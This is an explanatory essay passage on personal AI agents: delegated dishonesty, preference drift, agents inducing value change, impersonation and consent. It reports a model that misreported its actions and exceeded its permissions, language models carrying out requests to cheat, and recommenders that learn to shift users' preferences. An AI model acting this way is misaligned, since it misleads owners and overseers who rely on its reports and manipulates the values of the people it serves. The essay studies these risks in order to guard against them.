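| Rules | Set the number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
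| Training examples | Picked one of three datasets to train the program | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study with 801 people let participants in the delegation groups choose whether to use the program. About half did with each method, and the honesty of those who delegated was almost the same as in the first study. Because they had chosen to delegate, the first study is better evidence that the method itself changed behaviour.

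Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Turning a dial towards profit lets people leave the program to work out the lie, without putting it into words as they would by writing "if the die shows 2, report 6". Even with explicit rules, honesty fell further than the researchers had expected.

Part of the difference comes from the choices available. The researchers counted only one of the dial's seven settings, the one for accuracy, as honest, so a person who turned it at random would be honest 14% of the time, almost exactly the rate they observed. Similarly, one dataset in three was honest, so a random choice would be honest a third of the time. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, and when the dial had different labels. The exact percentages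 therefore deserve less weight than the order of the methods.

These methods roughly match the kinds of personal agent a hydrologist might use to answer her invitations. An agent that follows instructions resembles the rules, one that pursues a goal resembles the dial, and one that learns from her past decisions to predict her choices is closest to the training examples.

In that condition, one dataset contained only true reports, one only sixes, and one a mixture of true and inflated reports. Each showed ten rolls but just five of the reports. The researchers left out the other five to create some uncertainty and because programmers rarely inspect all their training data. A separate group mostly predicted correctly how a program trained on each dataset would behave. Participants who picked a dishonest dataset could therefore foresee the result without having to state it.

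Teaching by example gives a personal agent's owner the same convenience. Perhaps the hydrologist has told several organisers she would be travelling when she simply didn't want to come. An agent trained on her email might learn to use the same excuse. To get that excuse from an agent that followed rules, she would have to write "if the event sounds dull, say I'm away", and she might well decide not to.

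The comparison is limited because participants picked ready-made datasets instead of teaching the program through their own choices. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest, so a program trained on those reports would have been honest for nearly everyone. The dishonesty arose when people selected the examples. An agent that learns from everything its owner does may therefore be more honest than one whose owner can choose its training examples.

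In practice, owners do both. The hydrologist's mailbox records what she did, but she also decides which of the agent's mistakes to correct. If the agent invents a trip as an excuse and the organiser replies kindly, she may not correct it. An agent that treats her silence as approval would then use that excuse more often, without her ever having to decide that she wanted an agent that lies. Köbis and colleagues didn't test this kind of gradual teaching.

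Today's products mostly take instructions in ordinary language, which the researchers tested in two further studies. In one, 390 participants wrote instructions telling a person and a machine how to report die rolls. Participants classified about a quarter of their own instructions as asking for at least some cheating, roughly the same share as with rules. They didn't ask for detectably more cheating from machines than from people in this task, but they asked for slightly more in a tax-reporting task.

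Human and machine agents differed much more in their behavior than in the instructions they received. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, depending on the task, even though they earned more by complying. Four language models carried out about 60% to 95%. An owner who replaces a human assistant with a machine may therefore lose someone who would have objected. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are much less capable than those of late 2026, and newer ones may refuse more often.

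The most effective remedy was a sentence at the end of the instructions that forbade misreporting the die rolls under any circumstances. A general reminder about honesty and fairness was less effective. This result is discouraging because a maker of personal agents can't easily write a separate prohibition for every excuse, bill and form that an owner might delegate. After the experiments, 74% of participants in each of these two studies said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future.

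### When the agent misreports what it did

The owner of a personal agent often learns what happened from the agent's own summary, whereas a driver can look at the road. If the summary is false, reading it carefully doesn't help her. OpenAI faced this problem in September 2026, when it decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

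Kanchwala (2026), in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company's next Astra model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it accurately reported its actions. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, describes the model as more deceptive than earlier versions and says it failed to tell people about things it had or hadn't done.

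Honest reporting matters more when an agent works more independently, because its owner watches less of the work. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). However, the model gave a less reliable account of what it had done.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. An agent that gives up whenever a website rejects a password is of little use, but one that keeps trying may get in by a method its owner never authorised and may then leave this out of its report.

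The decision shows that OpenAI's tests can detect the problem and that the company was willing to cancel a launch over it. The models already in use may still make errors in their reports. OpenAI launched its dots the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, and an owner can't tell from the decision how often her own dot's reports are wrong.

An agent's report can omit an action it took or claim one it didn't take, and an owner needs different records to find each kind of error. If the agent sends an email and doesn't mention it, the message will still be in her sent folder unless the agent deletes it. If it claims to have declined an invitation but never replied, she has to notice that the reply is missing. A log kept by the harness is the best protection against both, because it can record each action without relying on the model's account.

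Even a good log helps only if someone compares it with the agent's reports. The hydrologist could do this for a random sample of actions. If her agent takes 200 actions a month and misreports 4 of them, checking 10 each month gives her about a 19% chance of finding at least one false report in a given month and about a 71% chance over six months. This takes far less work than approving all 200 actions, but she would have only a 5% chance of catching a single serious false report in the month it happened. For actions such as moving money, she would do better to check every one against her bank's records.

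## What happens when the owner's values change

An agent that predicts its owner well this year may predict her badly next year because she has changed. Suppose that in spring the hydrologist starts turning down evening panels she would have accepted the previous autumn. Her agent can observe the refusals but not the reason for them.

The owner may be accepting fewer panel invitations because her circumstances have changed. For example, the last train home may now leave before the panels end, so that each one takes up two evenings instead of one. In the preference model, losing the second evening lowers the chance that she accepts from 57% to 33%. Her values may have changed instead. If a panel still takes up one evening but she now minds losing it twice as much, the chance falls by the same amount. Both explanations therefore fit her replies to panel invitations. Her reply to a neighbour's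 dinner invitation might help to distinguish them, because the trains don't affect it.

An agent that confuses a change in circumstances with a change in values will make mistakes later. Suppose a hydrologist starts declining panels because the railway has cut the late train. If the railway restores the train, the hydrologist will go back to accepting panels, but an agent that had recorded a new preference for quiet evenings would keep declining them.

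The agent may also have helped cause the change. Change over time in an owner's preferences or values is called drift, and it is called induced drift when the agent helped cause it. If the agent has declined panels for the hydrologist since the autumn, organisers may have stopped inviting her, and she may have got used to staying in. She may be happy with her quiet evenings now, but that doesn't show that the agent predicted her wishes correctly in the autumn, because she may have wanted something else then.

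### How much people change, and how well they foresee it

The agent could ask its owner what she expects to want in the future, but people seem to predict this poorly. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, recruited most of their more than 19,000 participants through the website of a French television show. In their largest personality study, 7,519 adults filled in a short questionnaire about themselves. Some then filled it in again as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years from then.

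The researchers compared, for example, how much change 30-year-olds predicted for the next decade with how much 40-year-olds remembered from the last one. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted. The same was true of basic values, such as the importance of success or security, and of favourites such as music, food and hobbies. In a smaller study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago in the coming week.

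Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of their former selves. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, their predictions could still be right. The researchers had partly addressed this by comparing their results with an American survey that measured the same people's personalities about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, measured stability in the survey was 0.52. Remembered stability in the French sample was 0.51, and predicted stability was 0.65. People therefore seemed to remember past change accurately but underestimate future change, although the two samples consisted of different people who had answered different questionnaires.

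The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had another objection, which Berreby reported for the website Big Think. Someone can expect to change a good deal and still be right to predict "the same" for every item on a list. If each of five favourites has a 30% chance of changing, "the same" is the best guess for each, but there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) that at least one will change. Similarly, an agent that always acts on the most likely prediction could correctly expect its owner to change and never act on that expectation. The objection doesn't account for all of the findings, because the researchers also asked 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they expected to change, and found the same gap.

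Later researchers followed the same people over time, with mixed results. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used three rounds of a survey in which 2,390 Americans rated their lives from 0 to 10. Of these people, 37.7% accurately predicted how much their ratings would change, 26.4% expected too much change and 35.9% expected too little. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people did not underestimate change.

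*Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) analysed the same survey and concluded that people did underestimate how much their life satisfaction would change. It argued that the average can hide individual changes, just as the average height of a skyscraper's lifts barely changes even though every lift is moving. The two conclusions are less opposed than they sound, because most people did not expect too little change, but more people expected too little than too much, and the average error was small. Life satisfaction is not a value, so neither analysis helps much to predict whether the hydrologist will still care about public talks.

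In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. The Americans expected personality traits to change less than almost anything else on the list. But in surveys that followed 166,971 people in four countries, average personality changed about as much as life satisfaction, health, income and self-esteem, and often more. However, the Americans were judging people in general, and someone may predict her own changes more or less accurately.

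There is less evidence on values. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used long-running German surveys and found that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than earlier in life. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (2024) notes that only a handful of studies have followed adults' values over time. Many other studies compare people of different ages, so they can't separate the effects of aging from those of growing up in a different era.

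Because values usually change slowly, a change in the hydrologist's behaviour within a few weeks is more likely to come from her circumstances than from her values. The main exceptions are major events. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (2022) lists three possible sources of value change in adults: events that affect a whole society, such as war or a pandemic; physical decline with age; and life events such as marriage, parenthood or retirement. A new parent's evenings change, and her values may change in the same month, so an agent can't tell from her record whether her circumstances or her values changed her behaviour.

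### Giving recent decisions more weight

The usual way to keep up with a changing person is to count recent decisions more heavily than old ones. A simple method updates an estimate after each decision:

new estimate = (1 − r) × old estimate + r × latest decision

The learning rate r is between 0 and 1. To estimate how often the hydrologist accepts panels, the agent counts an acceptance as 1 and a refusal as 0. With r = 0.2, her latest reply has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%.

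Suppose she used to accept 60% of invitations and now accepts 30%, so the agent's estimate starts out wrong by 0.30. A higher learning rate corrects the error faster, but it also makes the estimate jump around when she hasn't changed at all. The third column of the table gives the typical size of those jumps when her true rate is a steady 60%:

| Learning rate | Number of past decisions that effectively count | Typical random error | Average error left ten decisions after the change |
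|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 39 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.28 | almost 0 |

No learning rate does well in both columns. People also give different answers when asked the same question two weeks apart, so an agent with a high rate would keep mistaking ordinary inconsistency for a change in values. The trade-off is especially hard for decisions that come up rarely. The hydrologist gets about 30 invitations a year, so ten of them take four months to arrive.

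A designer can set different learning rates, perhaps a high one for the owner's favourite lunch and a low one for her views on lending money to relatives. The agent can also ask her, "You've turned down several evening panels lately. Is it the trains, or would you rather stop doing them?" She can answer in a few seconds, and her answer separates two explanations that dozens of replies might not. Wu and colleagues want personal agents to detect when their policy no longer matches what the user intends, but they consider it an open problem to build a user model that is both stable and easy to update. ChatGPT's rewritten memory profile has no published learning rate, so users can't tell how quickly it discards old evidence.

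Language models have had trouble with changing preferences even when users mention the changes. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) used long simulated chat histories to test whether models could pick the reply that suited a user's current situation after her preferences had changed over many conversations. Leading models then, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.0, were right only about half the time. Newer models are much more capable and may do better. The test was easier than an agent's real task in one respect, because the simulated users talked about their lives, while many real owners never say that they have changed.

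### When the agent learns from its own actions

In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) expect an agent that learns from the results of its own actions to match its user more and more closely. But if the software saves the agent's replies as though the owner had written them, this feedback loop can slow that learning or even reverse it.

Suppose a share s of the replies in the hydrologist's record are the agent's, and the agent follows an imitation policy, accepting invitations as often as it thinks she would. On average, its own replies then repeat its current estimate and contain no news about her. Only her replies, a share of 1 − s, pull the estimate towards the truth. Each new entry therefore multiplies the expected error by

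1 − r(1 − s).

For example, suppose the learning rate is 0.2 and the starting error is 0.30. If she writes every reply herself, s is 0, the factor is 0.8, and the error falls to about 0.03 after ten invitations. If the agent writes nine replies in ten, the factor is 0.98 and the error is still about 0.25 after ten invitations. It would take about 110 invitations, or almost four years, to fall to 0.03. These figures assume that she never corrects the agent, and they don't describe any particular product.

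An agent that always sends the likeliest reply can do worse. Suppose it estimates that its owner accepts 60% of panel invitations, but she now wants to accept only 30%. The agent accepts every invitation it handles, so if it made nine in ten of the decisions it learns from, those nine are all acceptances. As long as its estimate stays above 50%, the estimate moves towards 93% (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3), and the agent becomes more confident that she would accept as its estimate gets further from 30%.

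The obvious fix is to label the agent's replies and leave them out of the estimate, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's cautious imitator does. Labels prevent the slide to 93% and stop the agent from counting its own repeated replies as evidence. But the agent learns no faster in the example with the imitation policy. If nine invitations in ten teach it nothing and the tenth reduces the error by a fifth, each invitation still multiplies the error by 0.98 on average. The agent learns slowly because its owner now makes so few of these decisions herself.

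A better fix is for the agent to leave some decisions to the owner even when it is confident. If the hydrologist answered three of every ten invitations herself instead of one, the error after ten invitations would average 0.16. The agent should choose these decisions at random, because if it asks only when it is unsure, it will never detect that its confident predictions are out of date. These questions add a burden that the simple rule for when to ask omits, since it weighs the benefits and drawbacks of one decision at a time.

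### Recommenders that change their users

So far, the hydrologist's values have changed for her own reasons, and the agent has not detected the change. Researchers who study recommender systems have examined how software can cause such changes. Their results come from mathematical models and simulated users, so they show how software could change a person's values but not how often it does.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interest in most kinds of item grows a little each time she clicks on one and shrinks a little each time she ignores one. Greater interest also makes her more likely to click. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, a person's interest in an item that keeps appearing will eventually move arbitrarily far from where it began, towards either fascination or dislike.

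A simulation then compared five recommenders, each showing the user five items in each of 5,000 rounds. The one given the items that would hook the user fastest pushed her interests to extremes the quickest, followed by one given perfect information about her current interests. Two that learned from her clicks while trying unfamiliar items were slower, and one that chose at random was slowest. Better predictions therefore sped up the drift. Continually adding new items could prevent it, because no single item then had to appear repeatedly.

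The recommenders in that model had no explicit goal of changing people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a system would learn to change them. A system rewarded for accurate predictions can improve its score by predicting people better or by making them more predictable. Ordinary training often doesn't teach it to make people more predictable, because it gets no feedback on how today's output affects tomorrow's users. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to do so hidden, and warn that a small change in the training method can expose it.

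Their simplest test asks a program to predict two random numbers. Predicting 0 for both gives the lowest immediate error, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable next time, which reduces future errors. Programs with ordinary training did not learn this trick. The researchers then trained a group of programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, a method called population-based training. Many of these programs learned the trick, even though success was measured the same way. In a simulated news service, the same method produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests.

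Moving each program between copies of the environment, so that it couldn't benefit from its own changes, solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. Makers of personal agents could create the same incentive by accident. If a company tries twenty versions of its agent and keeps the ones whose owners correct them least, it may select versions that understand their owners, or versions whose owners have become easier to please.

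Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed checking, before a recommender is released, how it would change users' preferences. They trained a model on records of past choices to forecast these changes. They then judged each recommender's choices by three sets of preferences: the user's preferences at the time, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have developed if the system had shown her items at random. The last set is a rough estimate of how her preferences would have changed without a recommender.

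The table shows average scores for simulated users. All three recommenders trained by interacting with these users directly. The last one also had to score well on the user's starting preferences and on the preferences she would have developed with random items:

| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Short-sighted recommender | Long-term recommender | Long-term recommender with a penalty for shifting users |
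|---|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The user's after random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender looks best if its choices are judged only by the preferences it produced in the user. Judged by her original preferences, those choices had slightly negative value. The penalty removed most of the preference shift and reduced engagement by about 30%. Results were similar when the recommender trained only on the forecasting model. However, the researchers designed the simulation so that changing users' preferences would improve the recommender's results, and they warn that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways.

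This kind of penalty also discourages changes that people would welcome. If an agent introduces the hydrologist to choral music and she comes to love it, the change counts as harm under the penalty unless she would have found choral music anyway.

### Writing assistants that shift opinions

The best evidence that language models can change people's views comes from experiments with writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested continuations from a language model that the researchers had set up to favour one side.

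People who wrote with a biased assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to produce a paragraph that matched its bias. They were also more likely to favor the same view in a survey they took afterwards without the assistant. Most didn't notice that the suggestions leaned one way.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a follow-up by much of the same team, covered several political questions in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not remove the effect, which suggests that a notice in an agent's settings would not solve the problem.

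The researchers made these assistants biased on purpose and measured opinions soon after the writing, so the experiments don't show that ordinary assistants cause lasting changes. But a personal agent drafts text for the same person every day. If the hydrologist's agent drafts an article on flood insurance that is a little more sympathetic to insurers than she is, she may sign it, come to agree with it, and leave it in her record as evidence of her opinion. An agent that had learned thoroughly from her old writing would instead keep suggesting what she used to think, which could make it harder for her to change her mind.

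### Which version of the owner to serve

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical model of the problem an agent faces when its owner wants different things at different times. In the model, a person has a changing state of mind, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, rather than one fixed function applying throughout, and the agent's actions can change θ. If no single plan is best under every θ the person could reach, the model can't determine which plan is right until someone decides which of the reward functions count.

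In one example, a man named Bob has an AI system that can show him conspiracy theories. At first he hates them and rates the one he sees at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. After three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him.

The same thing can happen with less sinister choices. Suppose the hydrologist receives one invitation a month to give an evening talk to the public. In January she believes scientists owe the public such talks, so she scores each one at 2 and a free evening at 0. If her agent declines the talks for three months, she loses the habit, and from then on she scores a free evening at 3 and a talk at −1. If the agent leaves the invitations to her, she accepts them and her values stay the same. The agent's best plan for the year depends on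 whose scores it uses:

| Values used to score the year | Accept every talk | Decline every talk | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hers at the time, month by month | 24 | 27 | Decline |
| Hers in January | 24 | 0 | Accept |
| Hers in December | 24 | 36 | Decline |
| Those she would have had without the agent | 24 | 0 | Accept |

Using her values at the time rewards the agent for turning her into someone easier to satisfy, though it seems natural because she is the one living through each month. The agent's choice also depends on how far ahead it plans. Accepting scores 12 over six months and declining scores 9, but declining scores higher in plans longer than nine months. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if the owner's average score after a change would be higher than the best average available without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

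Limiting an agent to short plans doesn't fully solve the problem. A clickbait headline, for example, works on a reader immediately, and an agent would have to plan further ahead to take into account that she will later stop trusting the site.

Judging the whole year by her December values makes use of hindsight, and people often judge better after an experience. But it gives the agent even more reason to change her, because her new values then apply even to the months when she still wanted to give talks. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles how developers train chatbots, in which people rate a reply after reading it. A model can earn a good rating by being useful or by flattering and persuading the reader.

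Acting on her January values protects her from this, but it can also hold her to values she no longer has. If she came to dislike talks for good reasons of her own, the agent would keep accepting them. Acting on early values can even lead an agent to encourage a change that its owner will hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would be miserable as one. An agent that acted on this ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him in that life.

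Scoring an agent by the values its owner would have had without it allows her to change naturally. However, nobody can observe those values, and the agent gets no credit for helping her grow.

Carroll and colleagues suggest a more cautious rule, under which the agent acts only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as good as having no agent. Declining the talks fails this test, because the January version of her would prefer to give them. Asking the organisers for daytime slots might pass, if it let her give the talks and kept her evenings free. But the rule often permits no action. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and conclude that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use.

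### What philosophers propose

Some changes are so large that the owner can't evaluate them in advance. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that having a child can teach a person something she couldn't have known beforehand and change what she cares about most, so she can't choose by imagining how parenthood would feel. Paul suggests that she can instead choose based on whether she wants to discover who she would become.

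An agent can't solve this problem by predicting more accurately. It might have data showing that most people similar to the hydrologist are glad they had children. But they are glad because of values that parenthood helped to create, as with her December values in the example. The data are evidence of what she would probably think afterwards, but not of whether she should defer to that opinion now.

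In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group and taking a weighted average of their utilities. Suppose the hydrologist's changed values get a weight of w and her January values get 1 − w. Her changed values score a year of talks at −12 and a year of free evenings at 36. Accepting the talks is then worth 24(1 − w) − 12w, and declining them is worth 36w, so the agent should decline only if w is more than 1/3.

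This makes the disagreement precise but doesn't settle it, because someone still has to choose w. The average also assumes that a score of 2 means the same to both selves, and no record of her behaviour can establish that. And the changed self exists only if the agent declines the talks, so the agent would be counting preferences that its own decision had produced. A simpler reason for a personal agent not to do this is that the hydrologist hired it to help with her invitations and never asked it to change her values. The agent should therefore leave any choice that could change her to her.

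### Owners who bind themselves in advance

Sometimes an owner expects their values to change and wants the agent to resist the change. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order her a burger. Asking her which instruction she prefers wouldn't help, because she has just told it. If the hydrologist set her $200 limit on flights to restrain herself, asking whether to buy a more expensive ticket wouldn't help either, because she is the person the limit was meant to stop.

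Parfit gives a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman will inherit land and plans to give it to the peasants, but he expects to become more conservative with age. He signs a document that gives the land away, which only his wife can cancel, and makes her promise not to cancel it even if he begs her. If he changes his mind in middle age, she has to either break her promise to his younger self or refuse what he now wants.

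The case for enforcing the earlier instruction is much stronger for Alice than for the nobleman. Her craving for the burger may pass within an hour, and she may be grateful the next morning that she didn't get it, while his new opinions may last for the rest of his life. An agent can often tell a craving from a change of values by waiting. If Alice still wants to drop the rule after two calm days, it no longer expresses her values, and the agent has little reason to enforce it.

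Waiting can be harmful, though. A fare may rise overnight, and the hydrologist may need the $420 ticket because her mother is in hospital. In that case her circumstances have changed rather than her values, and she would probably have allowed an exception in January if she had thought of it.

The agent can avoid much of this trouble by asking when she sets the limit: "If you want to go over $200 later, should I just remind you, make you wait a day, or ask your sister?" She can also name exceptions for emergencies and a date when the rule expires. She then knowingly chooses the restrictions she will face later, and the agent doesn't have to infer them from a sentence in January.

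An agent can make its owner wait before canceling a rule, but it shouldn't make the rule impossible to cancel. People are bad at predicting how they will change, so a permanent rule could bind the hydrologist to values she no longer holds. A waiting period gives real weight to her earlier wishes but leaves the final decision to her, because she has to live with it.

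## Writing and speaking as the owner, and whose consent that needs

An owner who lets her agent answer her email also lets it use her name. The hydrologist's colleague will assume she wrote the reply about the flood insurance panel, and he may judge from it both whether she is coming and how she feels about him. How mistaken he would be depends partly on how much of the message she saw before the agent sent it.

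### From an approved draft to a conversation

Suppose the agent drafts a reply, and the hydrologist reads it, changes a word and sends it. Most people would call this her message, because she knows what it says and will recognise it if the colleague brings it up. A politician's speech counts as the politician's own for the same reason, even if someone else wrote it. Her claim to the message is weaker if she approved it without reading it, as owners may do after several hundred good drafts.

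Suppose the agent sends the reply without showing it to her. If it only confirms a date, the colleague loses little by not knowing who wrote it. But some sentences imply something about the writer. "I was so sorry to hear about your father" implies that she has heard the news. If she hasn't opened the email about his father, the sentence is false, even if she would have written the same words after reading it.

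The agent can go further and hold a conversation. The colleague replies, "How is your mother?", and the agent answers, "Much better, thanks", and asks about his new job. He thinks he is catching up with a friend, but the owner doesn't know the exchange is happening. When they meet at the panel, he may mention things she has never read.

An agent impersonates its owner when it leads a recipient to believe falsely that the owner is personally taking part, and the difference would matter to the recipient. By this test, sending a draft the owner approved isn't impersonation, confirming a date rarely is, and carrying on a friendly conversation almost always is. The owner's permission doesn't change this, because the recipient is the one being misled. A single reply can turn a harmless exchange into impersonation, so an agent that handles scheduling unsupervised needs a rule for handing the conversation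 back to its owner when the other person brings up something personal.

### How convincingly a model can pass as one person

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested whether a language model could hold such a conversation with people who were close to the person it imitated. They built a system to imitate one member of the team, using ten years of his private messages. For each reply, the system gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a selection of his old messages, a short autobiography, his personality scores and a description of his writing style.

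Twenty of his friends, who had known him for 2 to 13 years, then played a game. Each friend chatted for up to ten minutes with two anonymous players about an imaginary emergency, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and guessed which player was the real man. The researchers told them only afterwards that one player was an AI system.

The guessers chose the AI system over a friend pretending to be him in 7 of 10 games, and over the man himself in 7 of 20. He was answering two chats at once in the latter games. With so few games, neither result differs reliably from chance, so the study can't show that the system imitates him better than his friends do or is less convincing than he is. More tellingly, when the researchers asked in interviews at the end whether any player might have been an AI, 14 of the 20 friends had suspected nothing, although the model was already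 well behind the best ones of 2026.

People are also too confident that they would recognise a friend. In 30 earlier rounds with only human players, they identified the right person 57% of the time but said they were about 80% confident on average.

The system's mistakes mostly came from overdoing his habits. It used too many emojis and opened three messages with "Yo bruh". It also didn't push back, as he would have, when a friend called him incompetent. The right tone depended on the relationship. An early version that drew only on family messages was polite and reserved, while one that drew only on his Tinder messages was aggressively flirty.

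These friends knew one player was an impostor and were trying to work out which one. Wellyanto and colleagues expect such a system to go undetected more easily in ordinary life, where people assume a message comes from the person whose name is on it.

### What a general permission covers

People who employ assistants don't approve every letter, so an owner can consent to messages she hasn't seen. If the hydrologist tells her agent to deal with invitations from strangers, she can expect it to decline some, and her permission covers those refusals. It doesn't cover inventing a trip abroad as an excuse, because nothing in her instruction suggested she would accept a lie in her name.

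Software permissions tend to specify what a program can access, but not the content of what it sends. Fast Company Middle East reports that Muse users can choose whether the agent may only read their email or also send it. Taken literally, permission to send lets the agent end a friendship as well as confirm a dental appointment, though few owners who turn the setting on mean to allow both.

An owner could give a narrower permission in a sentence or two: "Answer invitations from people I don't know. Don't give reasons, and don't apologise for me." This delegates the decision to the agent but doesn't let it make claims about her life and feelings. The permission will still leave gaps, where the agent might conclude that it needn't ask her about a particular message because she would agree to it.

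### Whether a predicted yes counts as consent

Medical ethicists have debated a similar question about patients who can no longer speak for themselves. Under the principle of substituted judgment, a relative tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this principle into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. A more accurate prediction helps only with the factual question.

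Relatives often wrongly predict what a patient would choose, so the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative in 2014, the patient preference predictor. It would use surveys of many people about hypothetical treatments to predict a patient's choice from characteristics such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that this uses the wrong kind of evidence even when the prediction is right, because it ignores the patient's own values and reasons.

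Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, tried to answer that objection by proposing the P4, a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own emails, medical records, questionnaire answers and other writing. They describe a 26-year-old woman, S, in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about what she would want. Even if a survey showed that most young women like her would refuse further tube feeding, a P4 might find evidence in her own writing that she would want it to continue.

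The P4 would also predict how strongly S held each preference and how she would want others to make the decision, including how far they should involve her family. Earp and colleagues knew of no working system of this kind. They argued that a P4 would need to be only somewhat more accurate than relatives to be useful.

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) replies that if the patient's records contain good evidence of what she wanted, her family and doctors would do better to read it themselves. Fine-tuning removes the date of a remark, the person she made it to and whether she was joking. If the records contain no such evidence, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general population but still sounds like her, so her family may mistake a guess for her own view.

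Another critic, Sharadin, found that changing the prompt can change the prediction, according to Marchegiani's summary of the debate. Battisti would have AI help people write instructions before they fall ill. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds the patient's relevant statements, quotes them with their dates and sources, and leaves the decision to her family and doctors.

Both sides have discussed as evidence the digital twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews. Marchegiani says the twins inferred preferences correctly 84% of the time and doubts that a fine-tuned model would do as well. But that figure is a normalised accuracy, and the share of answers the twins matched was well below it. The twins therefore support the P4 even less than Marchegiani allows.

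The dilemma is less serious for a personal agent, because the hydrologist's past replies to invitations can be good evidence of how she would answer the next one, even if none of them states what she wants. A search tool would return thirty emails and leave her to find the pattern. For a single important decision, though, seeing the evidence is more useful to her than a prediction alone. If the agent shows her the October letter to her sister, she can tell at once whether she still means what she wrote.

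Even a perfect prediction that a person would consent is not consent, because consenting is an act and the person hasn't yet done it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point about political theories built on imaginary agreements, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Someone who takes a neighbour's car without asking hasn't borrowed it, even if she would gladly have lent it, because she had no chance to refuse or set conditions. Her willingness does make the act less harmful.

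The medical rule is meant for patients who cannot answer for themselves. The hydrologist usually can, so an agent should not usually skip the question just because it is sure of her reply. Sometimes, though, she cannot answer in time. If an airline cancels her connecting flight while she is in the air and one hotel room is left, the agent has good reason to book it.

An owner can also consent in advance to her agent acting on predictions. If she tells it to accept or decline invitations as it thinks she would, she has permitted it to act on any reasonable prediction about them. The agent can't get that permission by predicting that she would give it, because acting on that prediction would already require her permission.

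The P4's second task, predicting how the patient would want others to decide, also matters here. The hydrologist may agree with every word of an apology to her sister but still want to write it herself, and an agent that predicts only what she would say will miss that preference.

### How recipients judge messages they think AI wrote

In *AI-Mediated Communication* (2019), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people how much they trusted Airbnb hosts after reading the hosts' profiles. Readers who thought AI had written all the profiles trusted the hosts about as much as readers who thought the hosts had written them. But readers who thought some profiles were written by AI and others by hosts trusted a host less when they believed AI had written that host's profile. Most inboxes now hold both kinds of writing, so the experiment suggests that recipients will trust a sender less if they believe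 AI wrote that sender's messages.

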